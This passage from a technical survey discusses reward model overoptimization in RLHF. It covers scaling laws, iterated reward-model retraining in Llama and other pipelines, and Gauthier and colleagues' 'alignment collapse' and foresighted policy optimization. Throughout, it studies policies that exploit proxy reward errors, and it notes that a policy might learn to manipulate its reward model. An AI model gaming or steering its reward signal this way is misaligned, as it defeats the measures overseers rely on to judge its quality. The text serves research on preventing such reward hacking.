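points of gold reward. If the gold reward has three times the variance of the noise, the policy receives 75% of the gain that its score promises. This is disappointing, but gold reward never falls as proxy reward rises. Gao and colleagues therefore attribute most of the decline to answers outside the training distribution, where the relation between the two rewards weakens, as it does for long answers in the length example. This is an interpretation of β. They did not measure the reward model's accuracy separately at each distance.

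True reward does not always rise and then fall as optimization becomes stronger. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) proves that, under certain conditions, the slope of true reward changes sign at most once, so true reward can rise steadily, fall steadily, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) lists the same four patterns and stresses that an imperfect proxy does not by itself cause a decline. The outcome depends on whether the proxy's errors favor the answers that optimization makes more common.

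### Reward model size, data and policy size

Gao and colleagues varied the size of the reward model while keeping the policy at 1.2 billion parameters and the training set at 90,000 comparisons. In reinforcement learning, α stayed nearly constant and β fell roughly linearly with the logarithm of the reward model's size. In best-of-n, both coefficients changed smoothly with size. Larger reward models therefore gave higher peaks.

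Training on more comparisons also raised gold reward and reduced overoptimization, but the coefficients did not follow a clear formula. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Repeating the same data barely helped. Random guessing gives a loss of 0.693. One pass through 2,000 comparisons lowered the loss to 0.686, and four passes lowered it to 0.684. One pass through 8,000 different comparisons, which takes as many training steps as the four passes, lowered it to 0.655.

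Policy size mattered less. Gao and colleagues optimized policies of 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters against the same reward model. The larger policy started with a higher gold reward and gained less from optimization. Gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence for both, with a similar gap between proxy and gold reward, although a more capable policy might be expected to find the reward model's weaknesses sooner. However, two sizes are too few to establish a trend, and both models are small by current standards.

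Adding a KL penalty had the same effect on gold reward as stopping earlier. For a given KL divergence, the penalty raised proxy reward but not gold reward. This result may depend on the training settings.

KL divergence is also a poor measure for comparing methods. PPO needed a much larger KL divergence than best-of-n to reach the same gold reward, partly because a policy can change in ways unrelated to the reward. When Gao and colleagues plotted gold reward against proxy reward instead, the two methods looked much more alike, and PPO reached a higher peak gold reward.

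### How much divergence a dataset supports

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, supply the missing formula for data. They find that the achievable gain grows roughly as

√min(log M, K),

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence that the policy may use. For small K, the gain grows with √K, as it does in the curves of Gao and colleagues. Once K exceeds roughly log M, the data no longer support further optimization.

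The formula comes from a simplified model in which the true rewards of possible answers follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. A policy that moves K nats away from a starting policy that knows nothing about rewards can gain at most σ√(2K), however good its information. The data set a separate limit. M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, and if only a fraction p of all answers are relevant to a given prompt, the policy has information about some 2pM candidates. The best of N draws from a normal distribution is, on average, at most σ√(2 log N) above the mean. Together, the two limits give

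gain ≤ σ√(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}).

Suppose p is 1%. The data limit is log(2,001), or 7.6 nats, with 100,000 comparisons and 9.9 nats with a million. Ten times as many comparisons add only 2.3 nats and raise the ceiling on the gain by 14%. Each additional nat requires about 2.7 times as much data. Aouad and colleagues construct policies that come within a factor of about √2 of the ceiling when both M and K are large, so the slow growth is not just the result of a loose bound.

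This limit differs from the one Ackermann and colleagues describe. The policy in the proof may use the comparisons in any way, so the limit applies even to a perfectly specified reward model. Misspecification can add an error that no amount of old data removes.

To test the formula, Aouad and colleagues used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and trained reward models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. They then measured the highest gold reward each reward model could achieve by choosing among up to 8,192 answers to new prompts. For the smallest reward model, √log M explained 99.2% of the variation in these peaks, compared with 80.3% for √M and 57.1% for M. The pattern held when random noise reversed a third of the labels. The exact form is less certain, because log M explained 99.0% and the difference was not statistically significant. For the two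 larger reward models, √log M fitted significantly better than log M when the labels had no noise. Under either formula, each tenfold increase in data raises the peak modestly.

All of these tests selected or reweighted answers from a fixed pool, without training a policy or using human labels. The figures in nats also do not carry over directly to PPO, which uses much more divergence for the same gain, so a PPO run at 40 nats is not necessarily far beyond what its data support.

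The theory further assumes that developers choose which answers to compare without knowing anything about their rewards. Iterated RLHF works differently, because each new batch of comparisons comes from a policy that has already improved. Gao and colleagues estimated the benefit of this from their own formula. If developers cover the distance d in k equal steps and train a new reward model for each, the total gain is

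k × (d/k)(α − β log(d/k)) = d(α − β log d + β log k).

Replacing the reward model at each of k steps adds βd log k to the gain. With α = 1, β = 0.4 and a total distance d of 4.48, where the gain from a single reward model peaks, four steps would raise the gain from 1.8 to 4.3. This estimate assumes that every new reward model has the same α and β as the first, and that distances add up across rounds. Gao and colleagues did not test either assumption, and they expect the formula to break down for very short steps.

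## What happens when the reward model is retrained over several rounds

Gao and colleagues estimated in 2022 that replacing the reward model at every step would raise the achievable gain, but left testing this to others. Some developers were already retraining their reward models weekly because the scores were unreliable on answers from newly trained policies.

### How repeated rounds became standard

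The survey *RLHF Deciphered* (2024) traces repeated retraining of the reward model to work on summarization in 2020 and to Anthropic's early assistants. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) split their comparisons in half and trained a reward model on each half. They then trained a policy against one reward model and scored its answers with both. The scores agreed until the policy had trained on about 150,000 samples. After that, the reward model used to train the policy gave higher average scores than the other. Reward models also became less well calibrated at high scores. Bai and colleagues blamed a lack of data, since the early policies had written few high-scoring answers.

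To address this, they trained the best policy they could, had crowdworkers compare its answers, added these comparisons to the old ones, and trained new reward models and policies on the mixture. They repeated this roughly once a week. RLHF tends to make a policy's answers less varied, which would narrow the next batch of comparisons, so they let crowdworkers talk to several versions of the policy at once.

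To check that the benefit did not come merely from more data, they trained two reward models on about 44,000 comparisons each. One used only answers from early models, while the other used equal parts of early-model answers, answers that an early reward model had picked as the best of several, and answers from RLHF policies. They trained a 52-billion-parameter policy against each reward model, using identical settings. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the policy trained with the mixed data. However, each policy was trained on prompts from its own reward model's comparisons, so better prompts may explain part of the difference.

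After retraining, the reward model's accuracy still varied with the source of the answers. The final version, trained on all the data, was 74% accurate on held-out pairs from early models, 70% on the selected answers and 67% on answers from RLHF policies. Bai and colleagues took this as a sign that good answers are harder to tell apart, so the lower accuracy is not necessarily due to drift.

Meta adopted a similar routine for *Llama 2*, collecting comparisons in weekly batches and training five successive RLHF versions. Its engineers warned that a reward model's accuracy can fall quickly on a new policy's answers, so they collected comparisons from the latest policies before each round. They also scored the policies with a more general reward model trained on public datasets. They saw no divergence between the two models' scores, and suggested that repeated updates might be the reason. For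 Llama 3, Meta ran six rounds. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that the reward model in each round was trained on all the comparisons collected so far, while the policy was trained only on the latest batches. The engineers also made the prompts harder as the policy improved, so both the prompts and the answers changed between rounds.

*CharacterFlywheel* describes Meta's social chat models, which went through 15 versions between January 2024 and April 2025. Reward models did poorly on batches collected after they were trained, but retraining largely corrected this. Adding the batch from December 29, 2024 to the training data raised accuracy on that batch by about 12 percentage points, for both "static" and "interactive" pairs.

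But a policy can still overoptimize a recently retrained reward model. On prompts from users, the reward model scored the twelfth version's answers above the previous version's 70.7% of the time, an unusually high rate. In a seven-day trial, however, engagement depth, which measures how much active users engage, fell by 2.9%. The engineers then optimized less aggressively, and engagement grew again with later versions. Engagement is only a rough measure of answer quality, but the drop did show that users had not benefited from the higher scores.

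Repeated rounds are now normal. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls a single pass rare in production, and Lambert describes modern post-training as a series of rounds in which a reward model or a language model judge scores new answers. A round that relies on a language model judge adds no new human comparisons.

### Four rounds in simulation

Developers usually change the data, prompts and training methods together, so it is hard to tell what retraining contributes. Wolf and colleagues varied three decisions separately in a simulation, using the 410-million-parameter policy and the gold reward model described earlier.

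| Decision in each round | Options |
|---|---|
| Which comparisons to train on | The latest; all of them; a fixed-size sample from all rounds |
| Which reward to optimize | The latest reward model; the mean of all reward models; their minimum; a single model with averaged weights |
| Where the policy starts | The fine-tuned policy π₀; the latest policy; a blend of the last starting point and the policy trained from it |

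In each round, the policy generated two answers to each of 1,000 instructions from AlpacaFarm, a public dataset for simulating human feedback. The gold model chose the better answer, and the researchers trained a new reward model on these choices. They then trained the policy for 6,000 PPO steps, measuring proxy and gold reward on 2,000 unseen instructions every 300 steps. They ran four rounds with eight random seeds for each combination of options except one, which had four.

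Retraining the reward model over several rounds helped. In the first round, gold reward collapsed beyond about 200 nats and became negative. By the fourth round, it stayed positive at large distances as long as each policy started from π₀, regardless of which comparisons the reward model was trained on. With pooled comparisons, the gap between proxy and gold reward shrank each round.

For most methods, however, the gains faded after about three rounds, and every method still showed some overoptimization in the fourth. Part of the problem was not visible in average scores. When Wolf and colleagues compared the full distributions of proxy and gold scores, the two distributions moved apart again at high KL divergence in every round, most rapidly in the first.

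Retraining may still be helping even when each round adds less than the last. In Gao and colleagues' formula, the benefit of k rounds is proportional to log k, so the second round adds log 2, or 0.69 units, the third adds 0.41 and the fourth 0.29. Pooling also increases the data from 1,000 comparisons to 4,000, and if the benefit grows with the logarithm of the data, it slows down at the same rate. Four rounds are too few to distinguish slow growth from a plateau. They also don't test the formula, because it assumes that the policy continues from where it stopped, and the most successful policies here restarted each time. Gao and colleagues also point out that retraining leaves the coefficient α unchanged, so it does not recover the gain lost to random errors in the scores.

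Two features of the simulation may have exaggerated both the initial failure and the later improvement. The first reward model learned from only 1,000 comparisons, and Gao and colleagues' reward models barely beat chance with fewer than about 2,000. The KL penalty was also so weak that policies could move hundreds of nats from π₀. A more cautious developer would have stopped much sooner.

### Pooling or replacing the comparisons

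Pooling all the comparisons gave the highest gold reward, especially between 50 and 200 nats. A fixed-size sample from all rounds did slightly better than the latest comparisons alone. Both options use the same amount of data, so this small difference reflects the mix of old and new answers. The larger advantage of pooling probably comes mostly from having up to four times as many comparisons. Wolf and colleagues likewise connect that advantage to the earlier finding that more data reduces overoptimization.

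The example of answer length shows how replacing data can go wrong. Quality peaks at 200 words, but the reward model can fit only a straight line. It learned from answers of 50 to 150 words to add half a point per word. Suppose the policy's answers grow to 250 to 350 words, and engineers retrain the reward model on those answers alone. It will then subtract half a point per word, ranking all the current answers correctly but every pair of short answers wrongly. This is an example of forgetting, in which new data overwrites a rule that still holds for the old answers.

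If the policy now moves equally far in the other direction, its answers return to 50–150 words. The next retraining restores the slope of +0.5, and the cycle repeats. Each reward model is perfectly accurate on the answers it was trained on, yet the policy keeps overshooting the best length.

Pooling equal numbers of answers from both ranges gives a slope of 0, because average quality is about 73 points in each. The oscillation stops, but the reward model now gives about 73 points to an answer of any length, including a 200-word answer worth 100. It cannot rank answers, and more ratings from the same two ranges would not help.

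Pooling helps a lot if the reward model has the L² term needed to represent the true curve. The earlier calculation used 10,000 ratings of short answers. If half of those ratings come from the longer range instead, the standard error of the estimated change between 100 and 300 words falls from 5.4 points to 0.19.

Pooling can even do harm when the reward model is too simple and the policy moves in small steps. Suppose the reward model is again a straight line. Each round's answer lengths are spread evenly over a range of 100 words, and the policy then shifts its average length by 50 words in the direction the slope favors.

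| Round | Average length, latest data only | Slope | Average length, pooled data | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 words | 0.5 | 100 words | 0.5 |
| 2 | 150 words | 0.25 | 150 words | 0.375 |
| 3 | 200 words | 0 | 200 words | 0.25 |
| 4 | 200 words | 0 | 250 words | 0.125 |
| 5 | 200 words | 0 | 300 words | 0 |

When the reward model is retrained on only the latest data, its slope reaches zero at the best length and the policy stays there. If the data is pooled across rounds, the old short answers keep the slope positive past that length, so the policy overshoots to 300 words, where quality has fallen back to 75 points.

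Real reward models seem to forget much less than the straight line does. In Wolf and colleagues' experiments, policies restarted from π₀ improved even when the reward model was trained only on the previous policy's answers. That would be unlikely if the reward model could no longer rank answers like π₀'s. *Mutual-Taught for Co-adapting Policy and Reward Models* (2025) found that training a reward model only on new comparisons made it slightly worse, and suggests that older data helps prevent forgetting. In *CharacterFlywheel*, pooling raised accuracy on the combined static data from 65.2% to 74.6% over four versions of the reward model without lowering accuracy on earlier batches. Meta's engineers credit this partly to consistent annotation guidelines. If the guidelines had changed, old and new labels could have contradicted each other.

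Repeated retraining is not guaranteed to converge. Wolf and colleagues draw on the theory of performative prediction, which studies models whose use changes the data they later encounter. A reward model is stable if optimizing a policy against it and then retraining on the new answers produces the same reward model. The theory guarantees convergence to a stable reward model only under certain conditions, including that small changes in the reward model cause only small changes in the answers. PPO generally does not meet this condition. In the length example, pooling twice as many short answers as long ones gives a slope of +0.014, and the reverse gives −0.014. Without a KL penalty, these two nearly identical reward models would push the policy in opposite directions.

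### Combining reward models from different rounds

Engineers can also keep the old reward models themselves and average either their scores or their weights. Averaging scores requires running every model during training, so the compute needed grows with each round. Averaging weights produces a single model, so only one has to run. With reward models of 70 million parameters, neither method clearly beat using the latest reward model alone, and both did worse than pooling the comparisons.

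With larger reward models (160 million parameters), however, both the mean score and the minimum score performed nearly as well as pooled data by the fourth round. Wolf and colleagues conclude that these methods need more capable reward models to work well.

The length example suggests why the minimum might work where the mean fails. One reward model adds half a point per word and the other subtracts half a point, so their mean is flat, like the line fitted to pooled data. Their minimum rises until 200 words and then falls, so it peaks at the best length, although neither reward model could represent a peak alone. This works because quality in the example has a single peak and because both reward models learned from ratings with a common zero. Reward models trained on comparisons have no common zero, and adding 50 points to every score from the second model would move the minimum's peak to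 250 words.

### Restarting or continuing the policy

Starting each round from π₀ was the most reliable option in Wolf and colleagues' experiments. Policies that continued from the previous round's policy overoptimized again in the second round, and their average gold reward never rose above zero in the third and fourth. Policies that restarted from π₀ improved every round with comparisons sampled the same way, so the new reward models were good enough to train a policy from π₀ but not to repair one that had already overoptimized.

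Wolf and colleagues attribute this to a loss of variety in the policy's answers. PPO learns from the answers the policy samples, so a retrained reward model can do little to promote a good answer the policy almost never gives.

They also tested a compromise, which sets the policy's starting weights in round k to

startₖ = (1 − η) · startₖ₋₁ + η · πₖ₋₁.

With η = 0 the policy returns to its previous starting point, and with η = 1 it continues from the latest policy. Intermediate values keep part of the last round's changes. Blended policies improved steadily on average, and more with the larger reward model, but the runs that had overoptimized most severely did not recover. Restarting avoids carrying overoptimization into the next round, but it repeats earlier training and may limit how far the policy can eventually improve.

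A policy can get stuck even if its reward is perfectly accurate. *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which the starting policy needs at most six samples, on average, to produce a best possible answer. Training with a basic policy-gradient method steadily raises the average reward, but the best answer becomes exponentially rare and progress nearly stops. A KL penalty toward the starting policy does not prevent this, because a penalty weak enough to allow a near-optimal policy is too weak to keep the best answer common during training.

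Their solution is to continue from the latest policy and use it as the new reference for the KL penalty. The penalty can then be strong, since the policy needs to move only a short distance before the next reset. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) reports that such resets also worked better in RLHF experiments than a fixed penalty or one that weakened over time. The theoretical optimum does not explain this advantage. With an unchanged reward r, two rounds of resets give

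π₁ ∝ π₀ · exp(r/β) and π₂ ∝ π₁ · exp(r/β) = π₀ · exp(2r/β),

which is also the best policy for a penalty of β/2 with π₀ as the reference. The paper attributes the advantage to the path that training takes, since the reset penalty keeps the policy close to answers on which the reward model had already worked well.

Wolf and colleagues also moved the reference to each new starting point, yet their continued policies failed. The likely difference is that their very weak penalty let the first policy overoptimize before it became the next starting point. Continuing from the previous policy makes more sense if its round stopped while gold reward was still high.

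When engineers restart training, they can preserve what earlier policies learned by including those policies' best answers in the new fine-tuning data. If the data comes only from the latest policy, the new one can lose earlier skills. The third RLHF version of *Llama 2* learned only from answers sampled from the second, and it became worse at writing rhyming poems. Meta's engineers then included the best answers from all earlier versions, which they say solved the problem, though they give no figures.

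Shorter rounds keep the reward model closer to the current policy. Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, compared several schedules using a policy with 9 billion parameters and a larger reward model in place of human judges. Their periodic method collects 25,600 comparisons per round, pools them with the earlier ones, and retrains both the reward model and the policy from their original weights. They note that shorter rounds improve results but require more computation. Because each restart processes all the earlier comparisons again, collecting 200,000 comparisons in eight equal rounds means processing 25,000 × (1 + 2 + … + 8) = 900,000 comparisons to train the reward models. With sixteen rounds, the total is 1.7 million.

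Their online method avoids this by continuing to train the existing reward model and policy, updating both after every 64 comparisons. Earlier online methods had improved for a while and then collapsed. Asghari and colleagues prevented the collapse by adding a small positive constant to the training signal. For each answer in a pair, the signal had been the predicted probability that people would prefer it, minus one half. With the constant, training slightly favors the sampled answers overall instead of reinforcing one exactly as much as it discourages the other. Combined with a method for choosing informative comparisons, this change needed fewer than 20,000 comparisons to match the results of a single round with 200,000. Continued training can therefore work when the reward model and the policy change together in small steps, at least with simulated judges whose standards stay fixed.

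## How the policy shapes the data that retrains its reward model

In iterated RLHF, people judge the policy's own answers, so a change in the policy later changes the reward model. PPO and GRPO ignore this effect because they treat the reward model as fixed while optimizing the policy. In *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF*, Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026) find that this omission can let true quality fall even while the reward model keeps learning from correct labels.

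### A leader and a follower

Gauthier and colleagues describe the loop as a Stackelberg game, a model from economics in which a leader moves first and a follower responds. The policy is the leader and the reward model is the follower. Let θ stand for the policy's parameters and φ for the reward model's. For each θ, the follower's best response φ*(θ) is the setting with the lowest average loss on the answers that the policy produces. The leader's objective is then

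F(θ) = J(θ, φ*(θ)),

where J is the usual objective, the average score minus the KL penalty. This assumes that engineers train the reward model almost to convergence between policy updates.

A variant of the earlier length example shows why it matters that φ* depends on θ. An n-word answer again has quality Q(n) = n − n²/400, which peaks at 100 points at 200 words. This time the reward model can only multiply the length by a weight w, so it scores the answer at w × n points. If all the policy's answers have about n words, retraining sets w = Q(n)/n = 1 − n/400, which gives n-word answers the correct score.

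Ordinary training holds w fixed, so each additional word appears to add w points. But each additional word also lowers w by 1/400 at the next retraining, which takes n/400 points off the score of an n-word answer.

| Answer length | True quality | Apparent gain per word (w) | Effect through retraining | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 words | 75 | +0.75 | −0.25 | +0.5 |
| 200 words | 100 | +0.5 | −0.5 | 0 |
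| 300 words | 75 | +0.25 | −0.75 | −0.5 |
| 400 words | 0 | 0 | −1 | −1 |

Ordinary training makes the answers longer until they reach 400 words and are worthless. Training that accounts for how the policy's answers affect the retrained reward model stops at 200 words, the best length. After each retraining, the reward model scores the policy's current answers correctly but misjudges the effect of making them longer.

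### Splitting the gradient

The same split exists for any policy and reward model that meet the theory's conditions. By the chain rule,

dF/dθ = ∂J/∂θ + (∂J/∂φ)(dφ*/dθ).

The term ∂J/∂θ is the usual policy gradient, which holds the reward model fixed. Gauthier and colleagues call the rest the parameter-steering gradient. It multiplies the effect of the reward model's parameters on the policy's score by the effect of the policy on those parameters.

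To find dφ*/dθ, they use the fact that the slope of the reward model's average loss is zero at the best response. The slope must stay at zero as θ changes, which gives

H · dφ*/dθ + ∂²Loss/∂φ∂θ = 0, so dφ*/dθ = −H⁻¹ · ∂²Loss/∂φ∂θ.

H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to φ. It describes how sharply the loss rises as the parameters move away from the best fit.

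This expression is hard to interpret, so they rewrite it with influence functions. These come from robust statistics and measure how far a fitted model's parameters would move if one training example received slightly more weight. For an answer y to prompt x, the influence is

I(x, y) = −H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(x, y),

where ∇ℓ is the gradient of the loss on that example with respect to φ. An example that the model already fits perfectly has a gradient of zero and no influence. A badly fitted example pulls the parameters toward values that would fit it better.

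When the policy changes, some answers become more common and others rarer, which changes their weight in the reward model's training data. The total shift in φ is therefore the sum of the answers' influences, each multiplied by the change in that answer's probability:

dφ*/dθ = E[I(x, y) · ∇log π(y | x)ᵀ].

Let ḡ be the gradient of the policy's average score with respect to φ. The steering gradient then has the same form as an ordinary policy gradient, with ⟨ḡ, I(x, y)⟩ in place of the score. (The angle brackets denote an inner product.) Adding the two gradients gives an ordinary policy gradient for an "effective reward":

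r̃(x, y) = r(x, y) + ⟨ḡ, I(x, y)⟩.

The added term estimates how the policy's average score would change after retraining if this answer became more common.

In the length example, suppose nearly all answers have 300 words, so that w is 0.25, and the reward model minimizes squared error. An answer of 320 words scores 80 points, but its true quality is only 64. If such answers became more common, retraining would lower w. The correction for this effect is −(80 − 64) × 320 × 300/300² = −17.1, which leaves an effective reward of 62.9. An answer of 280 words scores 70, but its true quality is 84, and the same calculation raises its effective reward to 83.1. The effective reward is within about a point of the true quality of both answers and is higher for the shorter one, while the ordinary score is higher for the longer one.

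### Alignment collapse

Gauthier and colleagues call standard training myopic because it maximizes the current score without the steering term, and they call the failure that can follow "alignment collapse." A score is the sum of true quality and the reward model's error. The policy gradient does not separate the two, so the policy shifts toward answers that the reward model overrates. New judgments correct the error on those answers, but only after the policy has shifted, and the next round of optimization pushes it into another region that the reward model has not learned to score.

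Their abstract makes a stronger claim, describing feedback that reinforces the errors the policy exploits. But when the labels are correct, retraining lowers exaggerated scores, as in the table, where w falls from row to row. These corrections are too small and come too late to reverse the policy's direction.

The loop can also settle on a bad policy. At 400 words, w is zero, so the policy has no incentive to change, and retraining on its answers gives a weight of zero again. In performative prediction, such a reward model is called stable. Wolf and colleagues describe a stable reward model as one that is not overoptimized and performs as well as possible on the answers it brings about. The 400-word reward model fits that description, yet the answers are worthless. *Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning* (2025) similarly argues that when the environment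 reacts to the policy, repeated retraining aims for a policy that is best in the environment it has created, and that such a policy can be far from the best overall.

Gauthier and colleagues prove that this happens with a linear reward model of any dimension when an "answer" is a list of numbers and the policy is penalized for large ones. The policy's best answer always points in the direction of the reward model's current weights, so people judge only answers in that direction. Their feedback changes the size of the weights but not their direction, so any initial error in direction is permanent. The proof's formula gives a final quality of about 3.9 out of 10 for a typical random start, using the constants from one of the paper's simulations, which has 50 dimensions. At that point the reward model's score matches the quality almost exactly, so further feedback changes nothing.

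Including the steering term does not guarantee good answers, because the leader's objective still contains only the proxy reward. Maximizing that objective also maximizes true quality in one case, when the reward model minimizes squared error and can add a constant to every score. Its errors on the current answers then average zero after retraining, so the average proxy reward equals the average true quality. This equality is not guaranteed when a misspecified reward model is trained on Bradley–Terry comparisons. Gauthier and colleagues note that the steering term gives a bonus to answers that push the reward model toward overestimating them. A policy trained on the exact effective reward might therefore learn to manipulate its reward model.

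### Foresighted policy optimization

Their remedy, foresighted policy optimization (FPO), adds an estimate of the steering term to each answer's reward, multiplied by a strength γ. For a reward model trained on squared error, the estimate takes one of three forms:

| Form | Correction | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | ⟨ḡ, I(x, y)⟩ | The inverse Hessian and the true quality |
| Relaxed | −(r − Q) · ‖∇r‖² | The true quality of each answer |
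| Lookahead | rₜ − rₜ₋₁ | Two successive versions of the reward model |

The exact form is impractical for large models because a reward model with a billion parameters has a Hessian with 10¹⁸ entries. The relaxed form replaces the Hessian with the identity matrix, uses the reward model's current parameters, and replaces ḡ with the gradient of the answer's own score. It matches TracIn, a method for estimating the influence of training examples, and needs only one extra gradient calculation per answer.

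The exact form estimates an answer's effect on the average score of all answers, while the relaxed form estimates how training on an answer would change its own score. Under the relaxed form, overrated answers therefore always lose reward and underrated ones always gain it, which removes the incentive to inflate the scores of other answers. In the length example, setting γ = 1/90,000 to restore the missing scale gives the 320-word answer 61.8 points and the 280-word answer 82.2, close to the exact results.

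But the relaxed form requires knowing the true quality Q of every answer it corrects. Developers who had that information could train the policy on it directly.

The lookahead form avoids this by comparing the reward model with its previous version. One training step on an answer changes its score by roughly the relaxed correction times the learning rate. Gauthier and colleagues therefore estimate the correction from the change in the answer's score between the two versions. If the last update lowered an answer's score, FPO treats the answer as still overrated.

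That assumption can fail after a large update. Suppose the policy's answers grow from 250 to 300 words and engineers retrain the reward model fully, so w falls from 0.375 to 0.25. The score of a 280-word answer drops from 105 to 70. The lookahead form then penalizes that answer even though its new score is below the 84 it is worth. Small, frequent updates make this reversal less likely.

For comparisons, they replace the error in the score with the reward model's overconfidence, δ, which is the predicted chance that people prefer the policy's answer y to a reference answer y′, minus the actual chance. If the reward model predicts 90% and the true figure is 70%, δ is 0.2. The relaxed correction becomes

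−δ · ⟨∇r(x, y), ∇r(x, y) − ∇r(x, y′)⟩.

The lookahead form estimates δ from the latest change in the score gap between y and y′.

### The ten-dimensional simulation

Gauthier and colleagues first tested FPO where they could calculate true quality. Each "answer" is a point in ten-dimensional space. Quality is 10 at a target point and falls along a bell curve to 8.2 at a distance of 1 and 1.7 at a distance of 3. The reward model is a neural network with two hidden layers of 32 units. In each of 4,000 iterations, the policy takes 15 gradient steps, then the reward model receives the true quality of five new points and trains on the latest 50 points.

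Under standard training, the policy first approached the target and then drifted away. With FPO's relaxed correction, it ended close to the target. This pattern held across five random seeds. The comparison gave FPO an advantage, because its correction used true quality while updating the policy, whereas standard training used it only to fit the reward model.

The tests of when standard training fails are more informative. Widening both hidden layers from 32 to 256 units (from about 1,400 parameters to 69,000) largely eliminated the collapse. Increasing the memory from one point to 500 did not reliably prevent it, but standard training came close to the target when the small network continued training on every point collected so far (20,000 by the end).

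Gauthier and colleagues emphasize that collapse is particularly likely when the reward model is too small to represent true quality. But the same small network did well with the full history, so its size cannot be the whole explanation. Forgetting is a plausible additional cause. The policy's samples had a standard deviation of at most 0.1 in each dimension, so 50 recent points covered only a small neighborhood, and the network could fit them while losing what it had learned elsewhere. A larger network might retain more, but the experiment did not test this.

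### The Llama pipeline

In the second experiment, the policy started from Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a language model from Meta with about a billion parameters. The reward model was a pretrained DeBERTa model in which only the final layer could change. A frozen copy of the Llama model took the place of human judges.

Each of the 500 iterations used one prompt. The policy wrote eight candidate answers of up to 32 tokens, and the frozen Llama wrote a reference answer. Standard training selected the candidate with the highest score, while FPO selected the one with the highest sum of score and correction. The frozen Llama compared the selected answer with the reference, and the reward model learned from that comparison. The policy learned to make the selected answer more probable. Both models updated their weights every four iterations, for a total of 125 updates each.

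The researchers compared the trained policies by having each one answer the 817 questions in TruthfulQA, a benchmark built around common misconceptions. Another language model, Qwen3.5-9B, chose the better answer in each pair without being shown which policy had produced it.

| Comparison | Wins | Losses | Ties | Win rate without ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relaxed FPO vs. standard | 440 | 256 | 121 | 63.2% |
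| Lookahead FPO vs. standard | 242 | 201 | 374 | 54.6% |
| Relaxed FPO vs. lookahead FPO | 446 | 232 | 139 | 65.8% |

The relaxed form performed clearly better, but it also had more information. It used the frozen Llama's judgments of all eight candidates in every iteration, 4,000 in total, while standard training used only the 500 judgments of selected answers. Part of its advantage may come from using those extra judgments to choose answers.

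The lookahead form is the fairer test, because it used the same judgments as standard training. Its advantage was small, with a 52.5% win rate when ties count as half a win. The reported p-value of 0.029 comes from a one-sided test, and a two-sided test gives about 0.057. On the 59 questions that Qwen classed as adversarial, the lookahead form won 21 comparisons and lost 17, a difference well within chance.

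The lookahead estimate worked better than the large-update example suggests. After the first 40 iterations, it had the same sign as the reward model's true overconfidence for 92.7% of candidates. It changed which answer was selected in 224 of the 500 iterations. The final result may therefore be weak more because a correct sign helps little than because the sign was wrong.

The frozen Llama's preferences are also a poor substitute for human judgment. It scored an answer by the probability it assigned to the answer's tokens, so "true quality" meant resemblance to what the original model would have written. The policy started from that same model, so rewarding such answers works somewhat like a KL penalty toward the starting policy. Relaxed FPO may have done well partly because it changed the policy less. A comparison with the untrained model or with a stronger KL penalty would help settle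 this. The Qwen judge assessed truthfulness, which was not what the frozen Llama rewarded, so the win rates do not show whether standard training lowered the quality it was supposed to raise.

Qwen was instructed to penalize confident falsehoods, which may have favored evasive answers. When asked what percentage of the brain people use, the standard policy answered about 2%, while the relaxed FPO policy declined to give a figure. But the FPO policy also answered that it did not know when asked to complete the name of the Gulf state "the United…", which the other two policies completed correctly. All three policies scored about 49% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, so FPO did not noticeably damage general ability.

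The experiment is also small in that it used a single random seed and the whole pipeline ran on a laptop in about ten hours. The theory also requires the reward model's loss to be strongly convex, meaning that it curves upward in every direction and has a single lowest point. Gauthier and colleagues tested this condition in the ten-dimensional simulation and found that it failed at all 81 points they checked. The relaxed correction still pointed in nearly the same direction as one calculated with the inverse Hessian, with an average cosine similarity of 0.96. But without a unique best response, the inverse Hessian no longer measures exactly how retraining would change the reward model.

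### Why drift shrank in other experiments

Wolf and colleagues found that the gap between proxy and gold reward narrowed over four rounds. This seems to conflict with a theory in which retraining fails to keep up with the policy, but their setup differs from the theory's in several relevant ways.

| | Ten-dimensional simulation | Llama pipeline | Wolf and colleagues' best method |
|---|---|---|---|
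| Reward model | About 1,400 parameters | Only the final layer trained | 70 or 160 million parameters |
| Data for each update | Latest 50 points | Latest 4 comparisons | All comparisons, up to 4,000 |
| Policy at the start of each round | Latest policy | Latest policy | π₀ |
| Rounds | 4,000 | 500 | 4 |

*Policy resets.* The results are most similar where the setups are most alike. Wolf and colleagues' continued policies failed to recover, and the simulated policy similarly drifted away from its target. The causes may differ, though. Wolf and colleagues attribute the failure to a loss of variety, whereas the simulated policy could still move, but the reward model sent it in the wrong direction.

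Restarting the policy also changes how the reward model's data relates to the answers the policy will produce next. A policy that continues from the previous round keeps moving away from the answers people have judged. A policy that restarts from π₀ can come to the previous round's answers again as it trains. If those answers were bad, the new reward model has already learned to give them low scores. This may explain why restarted policies improved even when the reward model was trained on only the latest comparisons.

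*Data retention and capacity.* Pooled comparisons cover both the start and the end of the policy's path, but they help only if the reward model is flexible enough to fit them, as in the earlier length example. The small network in the ten-dimensional simulation was flexible enough, since standard training on the full history came close to the target even without a restart.

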